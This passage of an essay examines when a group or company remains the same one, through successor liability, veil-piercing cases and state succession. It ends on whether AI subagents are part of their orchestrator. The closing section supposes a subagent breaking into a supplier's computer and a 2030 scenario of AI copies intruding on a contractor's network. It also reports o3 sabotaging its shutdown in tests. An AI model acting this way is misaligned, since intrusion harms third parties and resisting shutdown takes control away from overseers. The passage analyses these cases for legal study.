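Courts elsewhere may consider more factors. McGrath (2016), in *Corporate “Successor” Liability*, lists signs of mere continuation that include the same employees, products, premises and name. The second Alad would have had trouble denying that it continued the first by those signs. McGrath also describes a federal ruling about pollution at an Ohio paper mill. A company had bought a former operator's business and kept its customers and employees, but the court found no de facto merger. The buyer had not paid in shares, the buyer's owner had held only a quarter of the seller's shares, and the seller took five years to dissolve.

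### A ladder, a union and an asphalt cartel

Some other tests follow the business more closely, but each covers only one kind of obligation.

Herbert Ray fell from a ladder in March 1969, more than six months after its maker, the first Alad, had dissolved. The company had declared its known debts paid and given what was left to its shareholders, which was proper because the law didn't require it to set money aside for people who had not been hurt yet. The Supreme Court of California let Ray sue the second Alad, although none of the four exceptions applied, because the sale and dissolution had all but destroyed his remedy against the first. The second Alad had the first's designs and staff, so it could estimate the risk from old ladders and spread the cost over the price of new ones. It also profited from the first Alad's reputation, which the first Alad could not have enjoyed without being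 liable for its ladders.

This "product-line" exception covers strict liability, which doesn't require proof that the manufacturer was careless. In *Monarch Bay II v. Professional Service Industries, Inc* (1999), a California appeals court refused to extend it to negligence, so the owner of apartments damaged by a landslide could not recover from a company that had bought the assets of the engineers who certified the site. Most American states have not adopted the exception.

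American labour law has a test of "substantial continuity". The U.S. Supreme Court's *Fall River Dyeing & Finishing Corp. v. NLRB* (1987) concerned a textile-dyeing plant that laid off its production workers in 1982 and reopened seven months later under a new company. Thirty-six of the 55 workers on the new company's first full shift had worked for the old one, and they did the same jobs on the same machines under mostly the same supervisors. The Court held that the new company had to bargain with the old union but did not have to follow the union's old contract.

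Thirteen years earlier, the U.S. Supreme Court had reached the opposite result in *Howard Johnson Co. v. Hotel Employees*. The buyer of a restaurant and motor lodge had hired only 9 of the 53 former employees, and the Court ruled that it did not have to arbitrate with their union. Estreicher's *Successorship Obligations* points out that these decisions give buyers a strong incentive not to hire a seller's union workers.

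Under EU competition law, a company that takes over another's business can inherit its liability through a test of "economic continuity". Several Finnish asphalt companies ran a cartel between 1994 and 2002. Other companies bought all the shares in some of them, dissolved them and carried on their business. The city of Vantaa sued the buyers for the inflated prices it said it had paid. A Finnish appeals court held that each company was liable only for its own conduct, but the European Court of Justice disagreed in *Vantaan kaupunki v Skanska Industrial Solutions Oy and Others* (2019). EU competition law applies to "undertakings", which are economic units whatever their legal form. If the businesses before and after a reorganisation are economically identical, the reorganisation does not necessarily create a new undertaking that is free of liability. The court reasoned that wrongdoers could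 otherwise escape liability by restructuring.

Fasoula (2019), in *Extending the Principle of Economic Continuity to Private Enforcement of Competition Law*, calls this a "creeping harmonisation" of national civil law and expects buyers to need long, complex investigations before a purchase.

### The same sale under each test

Suppose the pump maker has assets worth 4 million and owes 10 million: 7 million to its bank and suppliers, 2 million to customers it overcharged through a cartel, and 1 million in back pay under a union contract. Its directors set up a new company, which they own and run, and sell it the whole business for 1 million. The old company pays this to its creditors and dissolves. The new company keeps the name, the products and most of the workers, and the sale contract says it takes on no debts. A year later, a defective pump made by the old company injures somebody.

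The creditors could have shared 4 million, or 40% of what they were owed, but they have received 10%. Whether the new company has to pay the rest depends on which test applies. No real company would face all of these tests, since they come from different legal systems. The first five rows follow the California court's account.

| Test | Bank and suppliers | Overcharged customers | Back pay | Person injured later |
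|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | No | No | No | No |
| De facto merger | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Mere continuation | Very likely | Very likely | Very likely | Very likely |
| Fraud | If proved | If proved | If proved | If proved |
| Product line | No | No | No | Yes |
| US labour law | No | No | Only if the new company is a disguise | No |
| EU economic continuity | No | Very likely | No | No |

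The sale is probably not a de facto merger, because the new company paid in cash. But the new company is very likely a mere continuation of the old one, because it paid too little and has the same directors. In Illinois, where courts insist on common owners, it might avoid the old company's debts if the old company had different shareholders.

The new company must bargain with the union because most of its workers came from the old company, but this alone doesn't make it liable for the back pay. It would be liable if it were only a "disguised continuance" of the old employer, with no substantial change in ownership or management. The U.S. Supreme Court has said that such a company takes on all its predecessor's legal and contractual obligations.

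Suppose strangers had bought the business for the full 4 million and run it the same way. The buyer would not count as a mere continuation of the seller in California, and there would be no fraud. But the injured person could still use the product-line exception, the union could still demand to bargain, and the overcharged customers could probably still sue in Europe.

The remedy also affects how much the creditors recover. If the new company is a mere continuation, it owes the unpaid 9 million and has a business worth 4 million. If it has no debts of its own, the old creditors could end up with 5 million, including the 1 million they have already received. Cancelling the sale and returning the price would leave them with 4 million, the same as if there had been no sale. They could get more under the first remedy because the directors lose the price they paid.

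### Phoenix companies

The directors' new company is a phoenix company, meaning it carries on a failed company's business without taking on its debts. McGrath quotes a 1992 American ruling that Congress did not intend polluters to die on paper "only to rise phoenix like from the ashes". But selling a failed business to its own directors can be proper. If nobody else would pay more than 1 million for the pump business, the creditors lose nothing by the sale and the workers keep their jobs.

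Under section 216 of the UK's Insolvency Act 1986, anyone who was a director of a company in the twelve months before it went into insolvent liquidation may not run another company with the same or a confusingly similar name for five years. There are exceptions, for instance if a court gives permission, or if the new company buys the business from a liquidator and notifies the creditors. A director who breaks the rule commits a crime and becomes personally liable for the new company's debts, so the old company's creditors gain nothing directly. The section doesn't apply if the directors have the old company struck off the register without a liquidation. In 2021 Parliament gave officials the power to investigate and disqualify directors of companies dissolved in this way.

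Australia's Treasury Laws Amendment (Combating Illegal Phoenixing) Act 2020 prohibits "creditor-defeating dispositions", in which a company keeps property from its creditors by parting with it for less than its market value or the best price reasonably obtainable, whichever is lower. If the company was insolvent or soon fails as a result, a liquidator can recover the property. Directors and advisers can go to prison for up to ten years. The pump maker's directors would have a defence if 1 million was the best price they could get. This seems a better approach than the British one, since the creditors' complaint is mainly about the missing 3 million, not the factory's name.

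In a 2018 report for three Australian government agencies, the accounting firm PwC estimated that illegal phoenix activity had cost between A$2.85 billion and A$5.13 billion in 2015–16. Most of the uncertainty was about losses to unpaid suppliers, estimated at between A$1.16 billion and A$3.17 billion. The National Audit Office reported that Britain's tax authority put its own losses at more than £500 million in 2022–23. Both estimates are rough because officials can count failed companies but have to guess at the directors' intentions.

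### The Texas two-step

A company can also try to leave its debts behind by splitting. Diamantis cites a report that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, under investigation for shredding documents about its client Enron, asked the government to let it spin off its Houston office and prosecute only that office. The government refused.

Texas law makes such splits unusually easy for civil debts. Through a "divisional merger", a company can divide into two or more companies and decide which of them gets each asset and each debt. In the "two-step", the company puts the lawsuits against it into one new company and its business into another. The company with the lawsuits then files for bankruptcy, which halts the suits and may force all the claimants into one settlement.

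The healthcare company Johnson & Johnson has tried this for claims that its talcum powder caused cancer, which it denies. In October 2021 it split its consumer subsidiary into a company called LTL Management, which got the talc claims, and another that got the profitable brands. LTL filed for bankruptcy two days later. Johnson & Johnson had promised to help pay the claims, presumably to answer the charge that it had moved assets out of the claimants' reach. But in January 2023 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit ordered the bankruptcy case dismissed because LTL could draw on up to about $61.5 billion in funding and so was not in financial distress.

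LTL filed again about two hours after the first case closed, with weaker financial backing, and a judge dismissed that case in July 2023 for the same reason. Johnson & Johnson made a third attempt in 2024, in Texas. It divided the renamed LTL again and put a new company, Red River Talc, into bankruptcy with a proposed settlement worth roughly $8 billion or more. In March 2025 Judge Christopher Lopez rejected the plan, finding serious irregularities in the claimants' vote and holding that the plan unlawfully released companies that were not bankrupt. Johnson & Johnson said it would not appeal and would fight the claims in the ordinary courts. In December 2025 a jury in Baltimore awarded one woman more than $1.5 billion against Johnson & Johnson and its subsidiaries, and the company said it would appeal.

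These rulings didn't abolish the two-step. In August 2025 another federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, let Bestwall's bankruptcy continue. The paper company Georgia-Pacific had created Bestwall in 2017 to hold its asbestos claims.

The two-step is a real case of fission, like the split at the Marlow law firm, except that the halves are deliberately unequal. Neither new company is the old one, so identity can't determine which of them owes the debts, and Texas law lets the debtor choose. For crimes, by contrast, both halves of a split company remain liable under the rule Diamantis describes. The judges who dismissed the talc bankruptcies decided whether LTL needed bankruptcy, not whether it was really the old subsidiary.

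### Russia, Yugoslavia and odious debts

States break up too, and other states then have to decide whether any of the new ones continues the old one. When the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, most of the other former republics supported Russia keeping the Soviet seat at the United Nations, including its Security Council veto. Russia counts as the continuing state, which means it is legally the same state as the Soviet Union, with a new name and less territory.

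Russia took on the other republics' shares of the Soviet debt through a bargain, although one might expect it to owe the whole debt anyway if it was the same state as the Soviet Union. The republics had first agreed to divide the debt, with 61.34% for Russia and 16.37% for Ukraine. When most of the others couldn't pay, Russia offered to take over the whole debt in return for all the Soviet property abroad. Ukraine never ratified its version of this deal. Russia paid off the last of the debt in 2017.

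Yugoslavia's breakup went differently. In April 1992 Serbia and Montenegro formed a new federation and claimed to continue the old state. The other former republics objected, and in September the UN Security Council declared that the old Yugoslavia had ceased to exist and that the new federation could not automatically take over its seat. The federation joined the United Nations as a new member in 2000, after the fall of President Slobodan Milošević. In 2001 the five successor states agreed to divide the old state's property and debts. The federation got 38% of the financial assets abroad, Croatia 23%, Slovenia 16%, Bosnia and Herzegovina 15.5% and Macedonia 7.5%.

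Russia had about half of the Soviet population, and Serbia and Montenegro had well over two-fifths of Yugoslavia's. That gap seems too small to explain why Russia counted as the old state and Serbia and Montenegro didn't. The two cases differed more in whether neighbours accepted the claim to be the old state, which supports Jansen's point that a group wishing to continue an earlier one may need others to recognise it.

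A state normally keeps its debts when only its government changes, but there may be exceptions. Federico Tinoco seized power in Costa Rica in 1917 and fell in 1919, and the restored government cancelled his contracts. William Howard Taft, the American chief justice, arbitrated the dispute in 1923. He held that Tinoco's government had been the government of Costa Rica, so its acts could bind the state. But although Costa Rica was the same state throughout, he rejected a Canadian bank's claim for money it had paid out knowing that Tinoco would use it for himself abroad.

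In 1927 the Russian-born lawyer Alexander Sack argued that if a despotic regime borrows to strengthen itself or to repress its people, the debt belongs to the regime and lapses when the regime falls. Later writers usually summarize his theory of "odious debt" as three conditions: the people did not consent to the loan, they did not benefit from it, and the lender knew this. It seems unjust to make people repay money that bought the weapons used against them. Applying the theory might also discourage banks from lending to dictators.

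The main objection is that a new government would always be tempted to call its predecessor's debts odious, so lenders would charge every risky country more. To avoid this, the economists Seema Jayachandran and Michael Kremer proposed in 2006 that an international body could declare a regime odious and make only later loans to it unenforceable. Nobody has set up such a body, and no international court has cancelled a debt on Sack's theory. After the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, some officials suggested that Saddam Hussein's debts were odious. In 2004 creditor governments cancelled 80% of what Iraq owed them, but on the ground that it could not pay.

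### Does the law track identity?

Judges often talk as if they were deciding whether the later group is the same as the earlier one. The European Court of Justice holds that liability is personal, so to hold a restructured undertaking liable, it has to say that this is the undertaking that broke the law. The U.S. Supreme Court says that a disguised continuance of the old employer is "in reality the same employer". These are at least partly claims about identity, and they explain why a company can't escape its debts just by registering again under another number.

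But many of the tests depend on facts that have nothing to do with identity. The clearest example is the price. If the pump maker's directors had paid the full 4 million, that wouldn't have changed whether their company was still the old firm, but the creditors would have had much less to complain about. Similarly, according to Financier Worldwide, the US Justice Department presumes that it will not prosecute a buyer for an acquired company's crimes if the buyer reports them within 180 days, cooperates, puts things right within a year and gives up the profits. Reporting promptly can't change whether the buyer is the company that committed the crimes.

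Discouraging evasion explains many of these rules, including the Australian law and the fraud exception. It doesn't explain why the second Alad had to face Ray's claim, because the court found no sign that anybody had meant to escape a debt. The court's reasons were to compensate injured people and share the cost fairly.

Each view of what makes a group the same fits part of the law. The legal view explains the starting point, that debts stay with the legal person that took them on, so lenders at least know whom to sue. This can't be the only rule, because that legal person may have no assets left within a week. Section 216 and the California test give the member view some support, because under both, it matters who was in charge. But neither makes the ordinary workers pay, although they are most of the group.

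The structural view fits the dyeing plant, where the same jobs and chain of supervisors continued under a new owner. It fits the restaurant and motor lodge less well, because they kept operating with mostly new staff. A structuralist would expect the group to survive this, but the Court required continuity in the workforce as well as the business. The commitment view fits the assumption exception and Russia's bargain over the Soviet debt, in which someone became liable by agreeing to be. But a stranger can also agree to pay a debt, so the agreement doesn't show that the debtor is the same group.

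The law best fits the view that whether a group remains the same depends on why we ask. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that a new employer may be "a successor for some purposes and not for others". If this means only that different debts pass to different companies, it is plainly right, but it doesn't require several kinds of identity. For example, the second Alad could owe Ray damages for a ladder that another company had made.

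## Is a subsidiary part of its parent company?

The second Alad replaced the first, but a company can also create another company and continue to exist alongside it. Suppose the pump maker wants to sell pumps in Portugal. It could open a branch in Lisbon, authorise a local dealer to make contracts on its behalf, or set up a Portuguese company and own all the shares. The same five people might do the same work at the same desks in each case.

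The branch is part of the pump maker, so its mistakes are the pump maker's mistakes. The dealer is a separate party acting for the pump maker, which makes him an "agent" in the legal sense, not a group agent. The Portuguese company is a subsidiary, meaning a company that another company, its parent, owns or controls. It could be part of the pump maker, like the branch, an agent in the legal sense, like the dealer, or a separate group agent that acts and answers for itself. If it installs a pump so badly that it floods a hospital and does 2 million of damage, and it has only 100,000, the answer may affect whether the hospital can recover the rest from the pump maker.

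### A boot maker and his company

English law starts from the case of Aron Salomon, a bootmaker who turned his business into a company in 1892. The law required seven shareholders, so he, his wife and five of their children took one share each, and he then took another 20,000. Trade soon slumped, and the company failed with nothing left to pay its ordinary suppliers. The trial judge held that the company was only an "alias" for Salomon and had acted as his agent, so he had to cover £7,733 of its debts.

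The House of Lords overturned this in *Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd* in November 1896. Lord Macnaghten said that in law the company was "a different person altogether". Lord Herschell objected that the company could not be Salomon's alias, because an alias is another name for the same person, and the lower courts had let the company make a claim against Salomon, which only a different person could do. Lord Halsbury argued that if the company existed, the business belonged to it, and if it didn't exist, there was nothing to be Salomon's agent. But a company can exist and still work as somebody's agent, as estate agencies do. The better argument is that a company does not become its owner's agent just because the owner holds the shares and takes the profits. If it did, shareholders in general would be liable for their companies' debts, and limited liability would be pointless.

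The judges had little sympathy for the suppliers, who could have checked who owned the company's shares before giving it credit. The flooded hospital, however, could argue that it never chose to lend to anyone.

### Asbestos in Texas

The Court of Appeal's *Adams and Others v Cape Industries Plc. and Another* (1990) applied the same rule to a group of companies, and to people in the hospital's position. Cape, an English company, headed a group that mined asbestos in South Africa. Its wholly owned Illinois subsidiary, N.A.A.C., marketed the asbestos in the United States, and some of it went to a factory in Texas, where workers fell ill. Cape and its subsidiaries paid over $5 million towards settling the first 462 claims. Cape then closed N.A.A.C., whose chief executive, Mr Morgan, did much the same work through a new company, C.P.C. When another 206 people sued, Cape took no part in the case,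 and a Texas court awarded them more than $15 million.

To collect the money in England, the workers had to show that Cape itself had been present in the United States. They argued that the group was a single economic unit, that the new arrangements were a façade, and that N.A.A.C. had been Cape's agent. The judges admitted that a layman might see little difference between a company trading abroad itself and trading through a subsidiary it fully controls. But they held that a court can't ignore the difference merely because justice seems to require it. They said a group has a right, "inherent in our corporate law", to arrange its business so that liability for future activities falls on one company and not another.

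The agency argument failed because N.A.A.C. had no general authority to make contracts for Cape and did a good deal of business of its own. The same argument can succeed on other facts. In a 1957 case that the Court of Appeal mentioned, the House of Lords upheld a tax bill because a subsidiary of the tyre maker Firestone had carried on its parent's business as an agent. The Texas workers would have lost anyway, because the judges also found that the American court had set the damages unfairly, without looking at individual injuries.

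### Piercing the veil

Sometimes a court does disregard a company's separate personality and holds its owner liable, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Lord Sumption stated the rule very narrowly in the UK Supreme Court's *Prest v Petrodel Resources Limited and others* (2013). The owner must already have a legal obligation and must deliberately use the company to evade it or frustrate its enforcement. His examples include a Mr Lipman, who agreed to sell some land, changed his mind, and transferred it to a company he had bought for the purpose. In 1962 a judge ordered both Lipman and the company to hand the land over to the buyer.

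The hospital would lose under this rule because the pump maker owed it nothing when it set up its Portuguese company, and so had no obligation to evade. Lord Sumption wrote that letting a company incur a liability in the first place is not an abuse and is "what incorporation is all about".

The case was about a divorce. Michael Prest used his companies as a "money box", but they had owned the seven houses in dispute since long before his marriage broke up, so he had not used them to evade anything he owed his wife. She got the houses anyway, because the court inferred that the companies held them in trust for him. This inference requires Prest and his companies to be different persons, since people don't hold property in trust for themselves alone. Some of the other judges doubted that Lord Sumption's analysis covered every case.

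Even when a court pierces the corporate veil, it disregards the separation between a company and its owner only for a particular purpose, so the company does not become part of its owner. Lord Sumption discusses a Mr Horne, who had promised not to compete with his former employer and then did so through a company. A court stopped both Horne and the company from competing, but Horne's personal creditors could not have seized the company's assets on that ground.

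### How often American courts pierce

American courts pierce the veil more readily. They typically ask whether the owner and the company were so closely united that they had no real separateness, and whether respecting the separation would lead to fraud or injustice. Three large studies have counted the results:

| Study | Decisions | Period | Share in which the court pierced the veil |
|---|---|---|---|
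| Robert Thompson, *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991) | about 1,600 | up to 1985 | 40% |
| John Matheson, *The Modern Law of Corporate Groups* (2009) | 360, all about parents and subsidiaries | 1990–2008 | 21% |
| Peter Oh, *Veil-Piercing* (2010) | 2,908 | 1658–2006 | 49% |

Thompson found no case in which a court had pierced the veil of a company with publicly traded shares. Courts held individual owners liable in 43% of the cases that involved them, and corporate owners in 37%. They also pierced the veil more often in contract cases (42%) than in cases about injuries and other torts (31%). This is surprising, because someone who signs a contract can ask for a guarantee first, unlike someone who breathes in asbestos. In a larger sample, Oh found that tort claims succeeded slightly more often than contract claims, and that fraud claims succeeded most often.

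Thompson also recorded the reasons judges gave. When judges called a company its owner's "alter ego" or "instrumentality", they pierced the veil over 95% of the time, but these terms mostly restate the conclusion. For more informative reasons, courts pierced in 92% of cases where they found misrepresentation, 73% where the company had too little capital, 67% where its owners had ignored formalities such as holding meetings, and 57% where the owner dominated it. Domination was one of the weaker predictors, presumably because most owners of small companies dominate them.

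These figures are a poor guide to how safe a parent is in general, because most disputes never reach a judgment. Of 1,000 unpaid creditors of failed subsidiaries, for example, 900 might have no case and never sue, and 40 might have such strong cases that the parents settle. If a judge decides the other 60 and pierces the veil in 24 of them, a researcher who reads the judgments will report a rate of 40%, although only 64 of the 1,000 creditors, or 6.4%, had a claim good enough to succeed. The figures for particular reasons are also weak, because a judge who has decided to pierce the veil will look for facts that justify it, and one who has decided against may not mention that the company was short of capital.

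### When the parent runs the plant itself

A claimant can also accept that the subsidiary is separate and sue the parent for what the parent did. David Chandler did this in *Chandler v Cape* (2012). He had worked for one of Cape's subsidiaries and been exposed to asbestos, and he argued that Cape had owed him a duty of its own to see that he could work safely. He won in the Court of Appeal because Cape knew a great deal about asbestos and had involved itself in the subsidiary's safety arrangements. Lady Justice Arden saw no need for the parent to have absolute control of the subsidiary. Solicitors Journal notes that people usually argue there was such control when they want to pierce the veil.

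The duty has limits. In *Thompson v Renwick Group plc* (2014), the Court of Appeal rejected a claim against a parent that seemed to do nothing except hold shares, even though its subsidiaries' operations were coordinated. The judges looked for evidence that the parent knew better than its subsidiary how to protect the workers, and that the subsidiary relied on the parent.

The UK Supreme Court extended this reasoning to people outside the company. In 2019 it allowed 1,826 Zambian villagers to sue in England over pollution from a copper mine run by a subsidiary whose ultimate parent, Vedanta, was British (ESCR-Net, *Vedanta Resources PLC and Another v. Lungowe and Others*). According to Regulation Tomorrow's *UK Supreme Court clarifies issues on parent company liability in Lungowe v Vedanta* (2019), the evidence against Vedanta included a report describing its board's oversight of its subsidiaries,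 the safety training it provided, and its public promises to fix the mine's technical problems. Owning a subsidiary only gives a parent the opportunity to manage it. According to a passage of the judgment that Watson Farley & Williams quote, what matters is how far and in what way the parent actually intervened, whether by running the mine itself or by supervising or advising the people who did.

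In *Okpabi v Royal Dutch Shell* (2021), over 40,000 Nigerians sued over oil spills from pipelines that a Shell subsidiary operated. A lower court had dismissed their claim against the parent, partly because Shell applied the same safety standards to all its companies. The Supreme Court let the claim continue. It said that group-wide standards can create a duty of care, and that controlling a company is different from managing one of its activities. The parent's staff may run the pipelines even if the subsidiary keeps all its legal powers. The court decided only that the claim was arguable and did not find the parent liable.

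The U.S. Supreme Court had drawn a similar distinction in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). American law makes whoever operated a polluting facility pay to clean it up, and Bestfoods had once owned a company with a polluted chemical plant in Michigan. The Court held that Bestfoods was not liable as an operator just for running its subsidiary the way parent companies normally do. To be liable as one, it had to have run the plant itself, particularly its handling of waste. This is hard to establish when the same people are directors of both companies, so courts presume that they act for the subsidiary when they do its business. But one Bestfoods manager, who held no post at the subsidiary, had played a conspicuous part in its decisions about toxic waste. The Court sent the case back for a closer look at his role.

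Under this approach, a parent that trains its subsidiary's engineers and inspects its pumps takes a greater legal risk than one that never asks about safety. This gives parents an awkward incentive to stay out of safety matters, although a careful parent should also have fewer accidents to be liable for. The approach doesn't settle whether the subsidiary is part of its parent, since an outside safety consultant who gives the Portuguese company negligent advice might also have to pay the hospital without being part of the company.

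### One undertaking in Europe

EU competition law comes much closer to treating a subsidiary as a part. It applies to "undertakings", the economic units discussed in the Finnish asphalt case, which can include several companies. In a 1974 opinion that the English judges quoted in Cape's case, Advocate General Warner considered an American company that traded in Italy through a subsidiary and was accused of breaking the competition rules. The European authorities could certainly have dealt with the company if it had traded there through a branch, and he asked why using a subsidiary should change anything. He thought that the rule in Salomon's case existed to protect limited liability, and that applying it blindly elsewhere would "divorce the law from reality".

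The European Court of Justice set out the modern test in *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2009). Several Akzo Nobel subsidiaries had joined a cartel for an animal feed additive, and the European Commission fined them and their parent about €21 million together. A parent belongs to the same undertaking as its subsidiary if it has decisive influence over the subsidiary's conduct. If the parent owns all the shares, the court presumes that it has this influence unless it proves that the subsidiary decided its own conduct on the market. It doesn't matter whether the parent knew about the cartel.

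Liability can also pass from a parent company to its subsidiary. The Spanish company Sumal bought two trucks from a subsidiary of Daimler. The European Commission later fined Daimler for taking part in a cartel of truck makers, and Sumal sued the subsidiary, although the Commission's decision had not named it. In *Sumal v Mercedes Benz Trucks España* (2021), the European Court of Justice held that a subsidiary can be liable for its parent's infringement if the two belonged to the same undertaking and the subsidiary's business was connected with the infringement, for instance because it sold the products the cartel covered.

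Because of that last condition, an undertaking's boundary depends on the infringement. If a conglomerate owns a truck dealer and a bakery, and the infringement concerns trucks, the dealer can be in the same undertaking as the parent, while the bakery is outside it. This is odd if "undertaking" names a single thing with parts. The condition makes sense for deciding who should compensate truck buyers, but it would be a strange way to decide what is part of an agent.

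### Four tests and two companies

Judges in these cases repeatedly ask whether the parent controls the subsidiary, whether the two share a purpose, whether the subsidiary has its own assets, and whether it makes its own decisions. The facts that the Court of Appeal recorded about Cape's two American marketing companies show how these four tests can give conflicting results.

| Test | N.A.A.C. | C.P.C. |
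|---|---|---|
| Control | Cape owned all the shares, and set policy and spending limits | Mr Morgan owned all the shares, but nearly all the business came from Cape's subsidiaries |
| Shared purpose | Marketed the group's asbestos, though it also imported goods from Japan to sell for itself | Took over the marketing of the group's asbestos |
| Separate assets | Rented its own office, employed four people and ran their pension scheme | Belonged to Mr Morgan, although Cape bore the cost of setting it up |
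| Separate decisions | Mr Morgan ran it from day to day, within Cape's policy | Mr Morgan ran it |

N.A.A.C. looks like part of Cape on the first two tests and like a separate company on the third, while the fourth could go either way. The English judges gave most weight to the third and fourth. European competition law would have started from the first and presumed that Cape and N.A.A.C. were one undertaking. C.P.C. was closer to an independent dealer with one big customer, though it had the same purpose as N.A.A.C. and the same man in charge.

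Control is a poor test of whether a subsidiary is part of its parent, because a prison governor controls prisoners who aren't parts of him. Sharing a purpose doesn't make two organizations one either, since many separate charities fight malaria. Separate assets matter greatly to creditors, but they don't settle whether a subsidiary is a separate agent, because a department can have its own budget and still be part of a company, and a person with no money is still a person.

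The most relevant test of separate group agency is whether the subsidiary makes its own decisions. On Pettit's account, a group is an agent if it forms its own judgments and keeps them consistent. A subsidiary whose directors sign whatever head office sends them doesn't form its own judgments, so it is a legal person but not a separate agent. N.A.A.C. seems to have formed its own judgments about everyday business but not about policy.

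An agent can also be part of a larger agent. A parliamentary committee, for example, reaches its own conclusions and may criticise the parliament's leaders. N.A.A.C. could similarly have been a small agent inside a larger one. The need to choose between calling it a part and calling it a separate agent arises mainly when a court has to decide who pays.

### Where a corporation ends

The main views of groups place the boundary differently. If a subsidiary is literally a part of its parent, then on Hawley's account its staff are parts of the parent too, though not necessarily members, just as a judge's arm is part of the Supreme Court but not a member of it. A structuralist could say that N.A.A.C. filled the position of American marketing agent in Cape's structure. But C.P.C. later filled much the same position, and any outside dealer could too, so filling a position doesn't distinguish a part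 from a supplier. Rovane's view is the most favourable to the Texas workers, because it counts head office and the subsidiary as one agent if they reasoned from one shared set of aims and beliefs, regardless of how they were registered.

Diamantis uses the rules about responsibility to find a corporation's boundary. American criminal law treats an employee's act as the corporation's own if she acted within the scope of her job and partly for the corporation's benefit. He infers that, legally, any single employee can embody the whole corporation, but its procedures, its computer systems and even its employees taken together cannot. This can have odd results. If one recruiter favours men, another favours women and a third is fair, the corporation discriminates in both directions and also doesn't discriminate. He also cites a ferry disaster that killed nearly 200 people. By his account, the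 manslaughter charge against the company failed because no single crew member had been grossly negligent, although the crew as a whole had been.

Ordinary people seem more inclined to judge the employees together, and Diamantis thinks they might also count a firm's systems as parts of it. But he reports that researchers have not yet tested whether people see workers whom a corporation controls but does not employ, such as contractors, as part of it. N.A.A.C.'s four employees raise the same question, since they followed Cape's policy but were not employed by Cape. Under the legal rule, they counted as part of N.A.A.C. alone.

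A parent company's responsibility for its subsidiary shows that the subsidiary is part of it only where no one can be held responsible for anyone else. Diamantis therefore relies mostly on criminal law, which forbids punishing one person for another's crime. Civil law has no such ban, and companies often agree to pay each other's debts. A bank that lends to a subsidiary will often ask the parent for a guarantee, which it wouldn't need if the parent already owed the money.

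## Is an AI subagent part of the agent that created it?

A bank can lend to a subsidiary because the law lets the subsidiary own things and owe money. An AI subagent can do neither, and no register shows the boundary between it and its creator. Suppose the pump maker asks an AI agent to find a cheaper supplier of seals. The agent creates five subagents and assigns each a country to search. One of them can't see a Polish supplier's prices, so it guesses a password and breaks into the supplier's computer. Ten minutes later, the subagent has reported back and no longer exists. The supplier will want to know who broke in, and it can't sue the subagent.

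### How an orchestrator makes a subagent

The agent that divides up the work is the orchestrator. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AOrchestra*, define an agent by four things, and their orchestrator chooses all four whenever it creates a subagent. For the Polish search, they might be:

- **Instruction:** find the price of 10,000 seals from Polish suppliers, delivered by March.
- **Context:** a drawing of the seal, and the names of two suppliers that the orchestrator has already ruled out.
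- **Tools:** a search engine and a web browser, but not the firm's email or bank account.
- **Model:** a cheap one, because the job is simple.

This orchestrator can only create a subagent or give its final answer. The subagent receives only its instruction and context. It typically sends back a short summary, any useful files, and any error messages. The orchestrator adds this report to its working text and decides what to do next.

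Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *MS-Eval* that widely used tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor work in much the same way. In their tests, each agent could take up to 100 steps and two hours, and up to 128 subagents could run at once, but no subagent could declare the whole task finished. Some systems keep their agents for longer. For example, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) build teams in *SemaClaw* from personas that last from one session to the next.

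The seal subagent never sees the firm's conversation with the orchestrator, or the orchestrator's reasons for dividing the work as it did. The orchestrator doesn't see the ideas the subagent tried and abandoned, and it may never learn about the password. But if both run on the same model, they share general knowledge and trained tendencies without having to communicate them.

When an orchestrator creates a subagent, the orchestrator usually carries on with its working text and the subagent starts a new one, so it is clear which is the original. This differs from fission like the split at the Marlow law firm. If the orchestrator copied its whole working text into a second instance, it would be less clear which was the original, because both would continue the earlier agent equally well. For an ordinary subagent, the question is whether it is part of the orchestrator, not whether it is the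 same agent.

### How many agents are eighteen Claudes?

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) tells a story set in 2030. A householder lets an AI app speed up his home internet. The app's agent, a future version of Anthropic's Claude, makes seventeen copies of itself. Some test the network, and others consult a service that runs on another company's model. Cheap open-source agents examine nearby routers and take advice from an outside mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the Claude that approved the connection.

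Even the number of Claudes is open to dispute. If there is one agent per model, the original and its seventeen copies are a single agent because they have the same weights, but that agent also includes every other customer's copy of the model. If the contractor had been using the model to guard its network, the same agent would have both carried out the break-in and tried to prevent it.

If each instance counts as an agent, there are eighteen agents. This fits how the instances work, since each has its own working text and one can approve a connection that does not appear in another's. However, the agent to blame may then have existed for only twenty minutes.

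One could also count a whole task tree as one agent. The tree consists of an orchestrator and everything it created, directly or through its subagents. The eighteen Claudes would then be one agent, and the service they consulted would be an outside supplier. This rule is easy to apply if somebody has recorded which agent created which, but it counts a subagent as part of the same agent as the orchestrator even if the subagent works against the orchestrator.

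Arbel and colleagues prefer to count coherent bundles of goals, treating AIs as one agent if the AIs behave as though they were pursuing the same goals together. The eighteen Claudes could then be one agent, eighteen, or any number in between, and some might form an agent with AIs outside the tree. Of the four, this is the closest to Rovane's view that an agent is a shared point of view. It is also the hardest to apply, because two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals, and nobody can yet determine an AI's goals from its weights.

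They prefer it because punishment deters an agent only if it interferes with that agent's goals. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. This won't deter Betty if she doesn't care about Anna. But suppose each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will then gladly confess to Betty's crimes and hand her own money to Betty before a court can take it. So the law has to treat the twins as two agents if they care only about themselves, and as one if they don't mind which of them succeeds.

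It is unclear which kind of twin an AI resembles. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when warned that the computer held the "only copy of you" and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models care about their copies. But the warning also made the shutdown sound more final, which alone may have changed what the models did.

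### Finding the human and finding the AI

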